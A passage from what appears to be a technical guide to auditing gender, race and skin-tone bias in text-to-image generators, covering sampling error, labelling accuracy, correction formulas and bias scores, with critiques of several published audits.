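These intervals account only for sampling error in the images, not for wrong labels or uncertainty in the reference. For example, a training share of 25% estimated from 500 captions, the number Seshadri and colleagues sampled per occupation, has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points either way. Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. With 151 occupations, about seven or eight of the 95% intervals would miss their targets even if the generator matched every target exactly.

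### Images from one prompt do not stand for all prompts

The interval of 13–29% applies to one wording. Drawing 10,000 more images from the same prompt would narrow it but reveal nothing about other ways of asking for the same occupation. For a claim about the occupation in general, wordings are a second source of variation:

variance of the average share = variance between wordings / number of wordings + variance within wordings / number of images

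Suppose the share of women averages 20% across all reasonable wordings of a prompt and varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. If an auditor draws 100 images from one wording, the 95% margin of error for that average is about plus or minus 30 points. It falls to about 12 points with ten images from each of ten wordings, and to about 8 with one image from each of a hundred. All three designs use 100 images, so an auditor who wants a general result should spread the images over many wordings. An auditor checking a single prompt, such as the default in a product, should draw them all from that prompt.

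Drawing only a few images per prompt also limits what a study can measure. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) gave 103 models 100 object prompts each and drew three images per prompt. That design can compare whole models, but it can't usefully measure gender bias in one occupation, because three men in three images are compatible with a true share of women as high as 56%. The four images per prompt from Klassert and colleagues are also too few for this.

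Pooling images from many prompts can also hide opposite skews, as in the example of the engineers and nurses. *OpenBias* therefore distinguishes a context-free score, which pools the images from all captions, from a context-aware score. The context-aware score assesses each caption separately before averaging, so opposite skews can't cancel out.

### Seeds, versions and access routes

A seed is a number that determines the random noise from which an image starts. With the same seed, prompt, model, settings and software, a generator will normally draw the same image again. Fixed seeds therefore let another auditor repeat the work. Using the same seeds before and after a change to the prompt also makes the comparison more precise, because it removes some of the chance variation between the two batches. But running the same seeds twice with the same prompt adds no evidence about the generator's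 usual behaviour, so the auditor needs new seeds for a second batch. If a service doesn't let users set the seed, the auditor can still save every image and repeat the whole run on another day.

A generator's name is not enough to identify what was tested. Tang and colleagues tested two different systems with similar names, Qwen-Image-2 and Qwen-Image-2512, whose bias scores were 23.7 and 37.1. They ran the first through its developer's API, an interface for programs, with automatic prompt extension turned off, and the second on their own computers. Users also publish modified versions of existing models. Vice and colleagues counted about 56,000 text-to-image models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On their measure of bias, which covers objects as well as people, versions adapted to particular art styles tended to be more biased than general-purpose models.

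A chat product may add a system prompt or rewrite the user's request, while an API may send the request to the image model unchanged, so results from one can't be assumed to hold for the other. The company can also change either one without changing the product's name, so a result applies only to the date of the test. An auditor should record the exact version, access route, date, settings and seeds, along with each original prompt and any rewritten version the service reveals. The record should also include refusals and unusable images, because leaving them out changes the total used to calculate each share. Tang and colleagues, for example, found that some emergency scenes had no identifiable bystander.

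## Labelling gender, race and skin tone

The 20 women in the invented audit are figures that a person or a program labelled as women. If some of the labels are wrong, the share of women is wrong too, and generating more images doesn't fix it.

### What a label means when the person doesn't exist

A generated figure has no identity to check a label against, so *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes its labels as estimates of "perceived" attributes. The accuracy of a labelling program therefore usually means how often it agrees with human viewers. Many researchers measure it on FairFace, a collection of face photographs that human annotators sorted into seven racial groups. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) point out in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* that a FairFace score measures how often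 a program matches the annotators, not how often it identifies someone's actual race. Measuring perception is still reasonable in an audit of stereotypes, because viewers react to what they see.

The result also depends on the categories, so race shares from two audits are comparable only if their categories match. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts people in images into White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. It leaves out Latino because that category covers people of very varied appearance. FairFace includes both Latino and Middle Eastern, so a person given either label in an audit using FairFace's categories would have to be put in another group or left out in one using *BiasIG*'s.

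Most gender labelling schemes allow only "male" and "female". Luo and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably infer a non-binary gender from appearance alone. That is a fair reason not to guess, but binary labels can't record whether a generator ever depicts non-binary people, and they force androgynous figures into one of two groups. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave human raters two more options, one for images where they couldn't tell the gender and one for cases outside the guidelines, such as a non-binary figure.

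### How well human raters agree

Lyu and colleagues generated 6,000 images from 100 prompts with three open models. Three of them first agreed on rules using 150 images. Two raters then labelled the whole set separately and discussed their differences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86. Kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

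A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when nearly all the images get the same label. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) had two people label 1,200 images of nurses, firefighters and CEOs, half of them from a generator modified to give more varied results. The raters agreed on the gender of 99% of the nurses from the original generator. But they had labelled almost every nurse a woman, and two people choosing "woman" that often without looking at the images would also agree about 99% of the time. The labels are probably right, but this batch can't show that the raters are good at telling men from women.

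Race was harder to label. The raters agreed on the race of 96% of the original firefighters and 74% of those from the modified generator. Corrected for chance using the totals for each label, agreement was about 0.81 and 0.57. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that their method blended features of different groups. An auditor who tests a remedy should measure agreement again afterwards, since the new images may be harder to label.

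### Labelling by program

Human labelling is slow, so most large audits use one of three kinds of program.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | People choose a category for each image | Slow, and raters disagree, especially about race |
| Face classifier | Finds a face, crops it and runs a network trained on labelled photographs | Needs a visible face and has fixed categories |
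| Text similarity | Finds the description that best matches the image | Picks a description even if the image shows nobody |
| Vision-language model | Answers a question about the image | The question can force a guess |

CLIP, the usual tool for text similarity, turns images and text into lists of numbers that it can compare directly. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning*, each group has several descriptions. The method averages their numbers and scores the image against each group's average. It also puts yes/no questions to a vision-language model and converts the model's raw scores for the two answers, *z*, into a number between 0 and 1:

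score = exp(*z*(yes)/τ) / [exp(*z*(yes)/τ) + exp(*z*(no)/τ)]

The setting τ controls how far a small difference between the raw scores moves the result towards 0 or 1.

Published accuracy figures for the same tool can differ widely. Luo and colleagues compared CLIP with ten human annotators on 1,000 generated images and found that CLIP got 71.4% of the race labels right. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95.3% for CLIP, but it used images from prompts that requested groups such as "three Black women" and treated the prompt as the correct answer. A generator probably draws unusually clear examples when the prompt names the group, so the higher figure may not hold for neutral prompts. On the same 1,832 faces, the FairFace classifier scored 95.7% on race and 99.7% on gender, while DeepFace, another common tool, scored 87.7%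 and 92.7%.

Accuracy can also differ widely between groups. Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested vision-language models on about 2,000 real FairFace photographs. InternVL2.5, the most accurate of them on race, matched 69% of the race labels overall, but 90% for Black faces and only 42% for Southeast Asian ones. When they cropped the photographs tightly around the face, the Southeast Asian figure fell to 19%. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 73% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. If it were used to label images from a balanced generator, Southeast Asians would seem underrepresented.

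Further training can help. Luo and colleagues trained a smaller version of InternVL on 195,028 FairFace images, and its accuracy in labelling race in their set of generated images rose from 74.3% to 98.6%.

Vision-language models are least reliable at labelling gender when the image gives no clue to it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on over 800 images made for the study, which showed faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations. A person checked that none had visible signs of gender. When asked what the figure was doing, three of the four models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When told to guess "male" or "female", all four labelled 88–97% of the hairdressers male, although women hold 92% of US hairdressing jobs. Neither label is correct for these images, so an audit that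 forced a choice would count men whom the generator never clearly drew.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, compares human ratings with those of two vision-language models. The correlation was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age. For less visible traits, it was 0.51 with one model and 0.60 with the other.

Kupssinskü and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, can often stand in for a human rater. It agreed with their raters on the gender of at least 90% of the nurses. On the race of the modified firefighters, it agreed with the raters only 59–63% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 74% of the time. Kupssinskü and colleagues also treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that GPT-4o and a human are equivalent, but a test on about 200 images can easily miss a real difference.

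### Measuring skin tone

Skin tone can be measured from the pixels, without sorting people into races. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, describes a typical procedure.

1. **Convert the colours.** The program converts the image to CIELAB, which describes each colour by lightness (L\*), position between green and red (a\*), and position between blue and yellow (b\*). Its designers meant equal distances in CIELAB to look about equally different to people.
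2. **Correct the lighting.** The program evens out the contrast in lightness and blends the result equally with the original. It then assumes that the brightest pixels outside the face should be white and shifts all the colours to match. A sunset or a yellow lamp in the background would break that assumption.
3. **Find the skin.** A face-mapping tool places 468 points on the face. The program outlines the skin, extends the outline up the forehead, and cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. Blush and other make-up on the cheeks remain.
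4. **Choose one colour.** The program sorts the skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour. It averages the largest clusters, adding them in order of size until they cover at least 36% of the skin, which limits the effect of glare and deep shadow.
5. **Match it to a scale.** The program picks the reference colour closest to the result.

The simplest measure of closeness is the straight-line distance:

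distance = √[(difference in L\*)² + (difference in a\*)² + (difference in b\*)²]

Balestri's paper gives this distance in one place and a more complex formula, CIEDE2000, in another. The two can pick different reference colours, so anyone repeating the work would have to check the published code.

The Fitzpatrick scale originally described how skin reacts to sunlight, mostly in white populations, and a picture can't show that reaction. Earlier research that Balestri reviews found that the scale represents darker skin poorly and misses differences in hue. The Monk scale has ten tones and was designed to cover the world's range of skin better. But in controlled experiments, changes in lighting, camera or background still shifted a person's place on the Monk scale by more than one step.

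Both scales also consist of ordered categories, and the steps between categories need not be equal. Balestri reports the percentage of images in each Fitzpatrick type but averages the Monk scores, which treats the steps as equal.

### What two commercial generators drew by default

Balestri used this procedure to audit Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator produced 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200. DeepFace detected a face in every image and labelled gender, race and age.

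It labelled 96.4% of all the figures White, with little difference between the generators. But women made up 93.7% of Gemini's figures and 29.4% of GPT Image's.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT Image | Fitzpatrick I–II (lightest), Gemini | Fitzpatrick I–II (lightest), GPT Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% | 69% | 89% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% | 28% | 94% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% | 51% | 90% |
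| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% | 69% | 93% |

Pooling the two generators' images gives 61.5% women, a fairly mild skew that describes neither generator. GPT Image's output also went from almost no women to nearly three quarters women when the prompt changed from "a human being" to "someone". Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier male skew, but the study didn't test this.

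The race labels and the skin tones gave different results. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's figures had Fitzpatrick skin type III or darker, although the totals imply that DeepFace labelled at least 84% of the figures for that prompt White. Some of those labels may be wrong, or the category may cover a wide range of tones. Either way, an audit of race labels alone would have missed a large difference between the two generators.

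Balestri also reports that women's skin measured darker than men's and suspects that warm make-up explains part of the difference. The results for separate prompts fit this pattern poorly. GPT Image drew the most women for "someone", yet its images for that prompt had the lightest average skin tone of all its prompts on the Monk scale. Make-up also complicates comparing skin tone between the generators, because Gemini drew mostly women and GPT Image mostly men.

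The study used the Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure APIs with default settings, so its results may not hold for the Gemini or ChatGPT apps.

### Correcting the share for wrong labels

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of women and 95% of men correctly. The figures it labels as women are then a mixture of correctly labelled women and mislabelled men:

observed share = true share × 0.90 + (1 − true share) × 0.05

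Rearranging gives the true share:

true share = (observed share − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1)

For the invented audit, this is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 17.6%. In 100 images, the classifier would label about two women as men and about four men as women. It mislabels women at twice the rate of men, but there are nearly five times as many men. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a third of the figures are women. The classifier overstates the share of women when the true share is below a third and understates it when the true share is higher.

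Lyu and colleagues measured several automatic labellers' accuracy separately for men and women. Applying the formula to their figures shows what an observed share of 20% could mean.

| Labeller | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | True share of women if 20% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 19.9% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 23.4% |
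| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 24.1% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5% | 37.4% | 48.7% |

CLIP-Uncertain is a version of CLIP meant to skip unclear images. It mislabels so many women that a nearly balanced generator would appear to draw four men for every woman.

The correction also widens the confidence interval, because it divides by a number below 1. For the invented audit, the interval of 13–29% becomes about 10–28%. Even this interval treats the error rates as exact, though in practice an auditor has to estimate them from hand-labelled images. The error rate for men, the larger group, matters most here. If the classifier labelled 91% of men correctly instead of 95%, the corrected share would fall from 17.6% to 13.6%. The same four-point drop in accuracy for women would raise the share from 17.6% to only 18.5%.

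Error rates measured on one set of images may not apply to another. GPT Image's observed share of women for the prompt "a human being" was 0.8%. Correcting this with the accuracy rates of 90% and 95% gives a true share of about −5%, which is impossible, so DeepFace must have mislabelled far fewer than 5% of the men in those images. Its errors therefore can't explain why the two generators had opposite gender skews.

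With more than two groups, the auditor needs the chance of every possible mix-up:

observed share of label *i* = Σ over groups *j* of P(label *i* | group *j*) × true share of group *j*

Solving these equations together gives the true shares. The solution becomes unstable when a classifier can barely separate two groups, and LLaVA-1.5 was poor at separating Southeast and East Asian faces. In such cases, merging the groups is more honest than reporting a correction that looks more precise than it is.

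### How well the correction works

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) gave the first systematic treatment of this problem for image generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. Their method, CLEAM, combines the two-group formula with a confidence interval. To test it, they had people label about 9,000 faces from each of StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two older generators that take no prompt, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion.

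| Images and labeller | Women, by hand | Women, by program | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 (about 97% accurate) | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 (about 86% accurate) | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual", CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person", CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The weaker classifier made StyleGAN2's output look almost balanced, although nearly two thirds of the faces were women. Even the classifier with about 97% accuracy was off by 3 points. Teo and colleagues note that some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements smaller than this kind of error.

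For Stable Diffusion, they computed confidence intervals by repeatedly sampling batches of 400 from roughly 500 images per prompt. The resulting intervals, only one to two points wide, show how closely the method recovers the hand count, but not how precisely it measures what the generator would produce next time.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and applies it to language models that grade answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to estimate the error rates from a separate hand-labelled set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for every model can bias a comparison between them if the judge is more accurate on some than on others.

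The same applies when comparing audits from before and after a remedy. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, a true rise of 10 points appears as 8.5 points in the invented audit, so the direction is right and the size is nearly right. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes a similar argument for comparing prompts. The FairFace classifier recognised only 70–80% of White figures in its validation images, which matters more when comparing results with world population figures than when comparing prompts. But the argument fails if the remedy makes faces harder to label, as it seems to have done with the firefighters.

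An auditor should therefore hand-label a sample of images from each generator, and a new sample after each remedy. Each sample needs enough people from the rarer group to estimate the classifier's error rate for that group. Training data used as a reference needs the same check, since Girrbach and colleagues also used classifiers to label the people in LAION-400M. So does any filter that uses a classifier to enforce a quota. For an audit of only 100 images, it is simpler to have two people label them all.

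### Figures that nobody can label

Lyu and colleagues' raters could not label about 12.5% of the images. Some showed nobody, some showed several people with no clear main figure, and others showed a blurred face or someone's back. CLIP labelled all of these images. A variant that skipped images below a confidence cutoff removed 98% of the images the raters could not label, but it also removed 81% of the clear ones and overstated one generator's bias by 27%.

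Looking for a face first worked better. The FairFace tool's face detector removed 72% of the unusable images and kept 98% of the clear ones. Lyu and colleagues then added a check for extra people and used CLIP to label whoever remained. This combination removed 83% of the unusable images and kept 97.5% of the clear ones.

Discarding images can skew the count. If a generator drew more men than women in helmets, or more women than men in surgical masks, a face detector would remove one gender more often. In Lyu and colleagues' data, raters labelled about 24% of all images as women, or 28% of the images they could label. If every unlabelled image had shown a woman, women's share of all images would have been about 37%. Reporting all three figures shows how much the missing labels could change the result.

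The labelling form should therefore include "cannot tell", with separate codes for no person, several people and a hidden face. Androgynous figures need their own category, because the face is visible and the ambiguity is in the image itself. The auditor should also decide in advance which person to label in a group scene. Balestri used the largest face, while Lyu and colleagues' program rejected an image if the second-largest figure was more than half the area of the largest.

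## Turning the labels into a bias score

With every figure labelled, the invented audit has 80 men and 20 women. Researchers usually reduce such counts to a single score to rank generators or compare results from before and after a remedy. Common formulas give values from 0.03 to 0.99 for this batch, and a higher value means more bias in some formulas and less in others.

### Common scores on one batch

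In these formulas, *p* is a group's share of the images, *q* is its share in the reference distribution, *k* is the number of groups, and Σ is the sum over all groups.

total variation distance = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

KL divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

normalised entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *k*

fairness discrepancy = √Σ(*p* − *q*)²

log-ratio Skew = the largest |ln(*p* / *q*)| of any group

| Score | Against parity | Against the workforce | Best value | Most sensitive to |
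|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.80 | Parity only | 0.50 | The dominant group |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | Every misplaced image equally |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.19 | 0.026 | 0 | Large gaps |
| Normalised entropy | 0.72 | Parity only | 1 | Near-total dominance by one group |
| Fairness discrepancy | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0 | One big gap more than several small ones |
| Log-ratio Skew | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0 | Small groups |

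Total variation distance, the easiest to explain, is the fraction of images that would have to switch groups to match the target, which is 30 of the 100 for parity and 10 for the workforce. The fairness discrepancy is a straight-line distance. Its maximum against parity is 0.71 for two groups, and dividing the measured distance from parity by that maximum gives 0.60.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. The workforce gap is a third of the parity gap, but its KL divergence is less than a seventh as large. A developer who optimises this score therefore improves it most by fixing the worst prompts and very little by closing the last few points. The value also depends on the base of the logarithm, so the same 0.19 nats becomes 0.28 bits in base 2. The score is infinite if the images contain a group that the reference puts at zero. Because KL divergence has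 no upper limit, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also reports total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL that stays between 0 and 1.

*HoloFair* (2026) uses entropy because it penalises a generator that collapses into drawing one group. Entropy falls steeply near that extreme but hardly changes near balance, so a 60/40 split still scores 0.97. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) computes both normalised entropy and a normalised KL divergence, but the second is one minus the first. The "effective number" of groups, *k* × exp(−KL), is 1.65 out of 2 for an 80/20 split. It can also be calculated from entropy, so reporting all three measures gives no more information than reporting one.

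A "Skew" score needs its formula next to it, because the name can refer to different measures. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the log-ratio in image search tests and for the average largest share in image generation tests. The log-ratio is very sensitive to differences in small groups. If women are 4% of construction labourers and 2% of the images, the log-ratio is 0.69, while the total variation distance is only 0.02. If the images show no women, the log-ratio is infinite.

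Zhao and colleagues generated ten images for each of 83 occupations to measure the largest share. Stable Diffusion XL averaged 83%, and their own remedy lowered that to 79%. The best achievable average is about 62% rather than 50%, because even a perfectly balanced generator usually won't split ten images five and five.

### Averages that hide bias

Pooling images across prompts can hide bias because opposite skews cancel, as with the engineers and nurses. If a generator draws 90% men for one occupation and 10% for another, the pooled images are 50% men, so their distance from parity is 0. Scoring the two prompts separately and averaging their distances gives 0.40. Averaging signed gaps would also give 0.

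*KG-FairDiff* (2026), which describes a prompt-rewriting method, reports both versions. Bias-W is the distance for the pooled images, and Bias-P is the average of the distances for separate prompts. With two groups, the distance used in both is the total variation distance from parity. The paper proves that Bias-W can never exceed Bias-P, because gaps in opposite directions cancel when the images are pooled. For gender, the two scores are equal only when every prompt leans the same way.

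The difference can reverse a ranking. These are gender scores for 100 occupation prompts before any rewriting, with ten images per prompt.

| Generator | Average over prompts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Zimage | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Zimage looks slightly more balanced than GPT-Image-1 when all the images are pooled, but it is more than three times as far from parity when each prompt is measured separately. Some of each per-prompt figure is due to chance. With ten single portraits per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator would average 0.12. Half of these prompts requested groups, which give more faces and so less noise, and chance can't explain Zimage's 0.32 even without that reduction. The GPT-Image-1 figures need some caution because *KG-FairDiff* prints exactly the same results for GPT-5-image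 in every column, which looks like a copying error.

Measuring gender and race separately can hide bias within a single prompt. If a batch contains 50 White men and 50 Black women, gender and race are each split evenly, but no Black men or White women appear. The distance from a target of 25% for each of the four combined groups is 0.50.

Luo and colleagues found a milder real case. SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, drew women in 51% of its images for the prompt "tennis player". When the prompt also named a race, the share of women was 56% for White players, 40% for Black, 35% for East Asian and 22% for South Asian players. An auditor who checked only the prompt without a race would have reported a nearly equal gender balance.

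An auditor can score the worst case instead of the average. *Multi-Group Proportional Representations for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung et al., 2025) measures the largest deviation across a chosen set of groups, including combined ones, so that well-represented groups can't offset a missing one. But splitting images into more groups adds noise. With 100 images, a balanced generator would score about 0.04 on average for two genders and about 0.11 for eight combinations of gender and race. Scores based on different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable unless the auditor also reports the score expected by chance.

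### An audit by occupation, place and surname

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, scored each prompt against a matching population. They used three templates: "A person who works as a [occupation]", "A person from [geographic area]" and "A person with the last name [surname]". They filled each template with 50 occupations, places or surnames, chosen from those with the highest shares of each racial group in US census data, and added a fixed style instruction for a plain ID photograph. With 100 images per prompt, each of the three generators produced 15,000 images.

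The templates come from American anti-discrimination law, where courts and agencies often lack direct evidence of intent and so look at proxies, which are neutral facts that correlate with race. An employer's bias against "ethnic" names can indicate national-origin discrimination, and a lender's refusal of mortgages by neighbourhood can indicate racial discrimination. Mucher and colleagues want an audit that a public school could use when it buys an image generator. They cite the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Harvard admissions, which restated that racial balancing is "patently unconstitutional", and they warn that requiring a company to meet demographic targets could count as compelled speech. Measuring and disclosing what a generator draws is arguably safer, because it doesn't dictate the output. That advantage would shrink if the school set a maximum allowed distance from the census shares,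 since those shares would then be a demographic target.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each figure as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. Two members of the team also labelled 300 of the images. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between them and Gemini. Agreement was only 0.46 for the Hispanic category, which Gemini often chose for figures the people had labelled White. The White and Hispanic shares are therefore less reliable than the overall agreement suggests.

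The table shows the average total variation distance from the census.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Place | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Surname | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Stable Diffusion was clearly the furthest from the census, and the other two tied. The paper's confidence intervals are about 0.01 wide, which is too narrow for conclusions about prompts in general. Scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so an average over 150 prompts has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03.

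The averages also combine very different results for individual prompts. Every generator came within 0.1 of the census for Schmidt, Chen and Kim, surnames that point strongly to one origin. But the generators drew too few Black people for Charles, a surname with a larger Black share.

All three generators underrepresented Black people overall, Imagen most severely. It fell short of Black people's census share in every prompt where that share was above 5%, and it overrepresented White people by 20% in the occupation prompts. Its tie with Flux doesn't reflect this, because a distance score measures the size of a deviation but not which groups are over- or underrepresented.

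Stable Diffusion's distance was large partly because it drew fewer White people than the census records and more Asian people, for example as CEOs. It also produced the most varied skin tones and the darkest on average. A school that chose by distance alone would pick Imagen instead, which had the lightest and most uniform skin tones of the three. Mucher and colleagues advise against using the distance on its own, and they don't recommend the census as the ideal.

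Anyone can repeat the audit with the University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, a public tool that generates all 15,000 images with any model available through Replicate, a hosting service. A full run takes hours, and the price depends on the model.

### When one group's images look alike

None of these scores shows whether a generator draws one group with less variety than another. To test that, Mucher and colleagues calculated a homogeneity gap:

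homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity to images outside it

The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their numerical representations. If pairs of women averaged 0.40 and mixed pairs of a woman and a man averaged 0.30, the gap for women would be 0.10. The team ran the calculation with CLIP, which responds to the whole picture, and with a face-recognition network.

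In all three generators, images labelled Black resembled one another more than images of any other racial group did. The gap for their faces was 0.110 in Flux, which otherwise drew the most varied faces. For images labelled Asian, the gap was larger for the whole picture than for the face (0.106 against 0.083 in Imagen), which suggests repetition in clothing, pose or style as well as in faces. Imagen's darkest-skinned faces had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for the next band of skin tones, but Imagen drew only 40 images in the darkest band.

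Some of this may come from the method. Members of a group share features, so a gap of zero is not a sensible target, and the result depends on the face-recognition network, as it did for AlDahoul and colleagues. The mix of prompts also matters. Imagen produced only 172 images labelled Black, and if most of them came from a few cities or surnames, they would look alike partly because their prompts were the same. An auditor can check for both problems by running the measure on real ID photographs and comparing groups within the same prompt.

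### Composite scores and the masked surgeons

A composite score merges several measures into one. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, compute thirteen measures on about 1,570 images and combine three of them:

composite bias = [parity difference + (1 − normalised entropy) + stereotype score] / 3

A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst. The parity difference is the gap between two groups' shares, which is 0.60 in the invented audit. The stereotype score uses machine-written captions of the images and divides the number of stereotyped words by the total number of stereotyped and diverse words. The composite's first two terms both measure imbalance, so it counts imbalance twice.

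Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open model, got the best result in the study, a composite of 0.06, for "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital". The project's results page, T2I-BiasBench's *Beauty Standards*, gives the counts: 24 men, 34 women and 42 figures of unknown gender, hidden by masks, caps and gowns. The calculation treated "unknown" as a third gender, and since the three groups were of fairly similar size, entropy was close to its maximum. The stereotype term also seems to be missing, because 0.06 is the average of the other two. Depending on the gender of the unknown figures, women could have been 34% to 76% of these surgeons. 84% of the doctors were White, which a gender score does not measure.

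Masks can lower the score even when the generator draws the same people. If they hid half of the men and half of the women in the invented audit, leaving 40 men, 10 women and 50 unknown, the average of the two imbalance terms would fall from 0.44 to 0.22.

Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that the masks artificially lower the score, but later recommend adding protective clothing to prompts as a remedy that needs no retraining. Hiding a surgeon's face may spare viewers a stereotype, but the lower score isn't evidence that the bias has gone, because it doesn't show whom the generator would draw without the mask.

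Groups that never appear cause a second problem. All 15 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's surgeons were women, and its composite was 1.00. Yet the study gives it 0.00 for "bias amplification", which it defines as Σ |*p* − 1/*k*|. With two possible genders, that sum should be 1.0. A result of 0.00 makes sense only if the program set *k* to the number of groups that appeared, which was one.

The KL divergences for "the most beautiful person in the world" fit the same explanation. Stable Diffusion's published value of 0.77 matches a reference of five labels, and Gemini's 0.063 matches a reference of four. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that Gemini's ethnic skew is twelve times smaller than Stable Diffusion's. Against a common list of six groups, the values would be about 0.95 and 0.47, roughly a twofold difference. An auditor should fix the list of groups before counting, so that groups absent from the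 images still count toward the score.

The same study's "bias amplification" formula compares each group's share of the images with an equal share. It doesn't use the training data, yet the study treats a score above 1.0 as evidence that a generator exaggerates the bias in that data. With two groups, the score can't exceed 1.0.

The overall ranking is fragile too. Two of the five prompts were for an animal and an insect, and their diversity scores count toward each generator's average. Recalculating the averages from the published scores changes the order.

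| Generator | All five prompts | The three prompts with people | Without the surgeons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| BK-SDM Base | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Koala Lightning | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Leaving out the masked surgeons drops Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the best average of the four to the third best, and moves Gemini from last to first.

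### Two separate scores in BiasIG

*BiasIG*, by Luo and colleagues, has 47,040 prompts and keeps apart some of the things that a composite merges. Its score for neutral prompts compares the generated shares with world population figures or, for occupations, US labour statistics:

score = ½ × [1 + Σ *pq* / √(Σ *p*² × Σ *q*²)]

A perfect match gives 1. The invented batch has only 20 women in 100 images, yet it scores 0.93 against parity and 0.99 against the workforce. Even a generator that drew only men would score 0.85 against parity. The eight general-purpose generators in the study averaged between 82 and 89 out of 100 over gender, race and age. Those averages are not good, because even very skewed output gets a high score, and a difference of a few points can reflect a large difference in shares.

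The second score asks what kind of skew a generator has, using pairs of favourable and unfavourable prompts such as "rich" and "poor". If a generator draws too many White people for both, Luo and colleagues call the bias "ignorance". If it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor", they call it "discrimination". The factor starts at 0.5, and each pair of prompts moves it by

weight × [(gap for the favourable prompt)² + (gap for the unfavourable prompt)²]

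upwards for discrimination and downwards for ignorance. Suppose White people should make up 60% of both sets but make up 80% of the "rich" and 40% of the "poor". The pooled share is exactly 60%, so a pooled distance would be 0, but this factor rises. All eight generators scored between 0.62 and 0.66, which leans towards discrimination. Since pairs that move the factor in opposite directions cancel out, a result near 0.5 could come from a balanced generator or from one with both kinds of bias.

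### Numbers to report together

Each of these scores leaves out something that another one catches, so an audit report should give a small set side by side.

| Number | In the invented audit | Error it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
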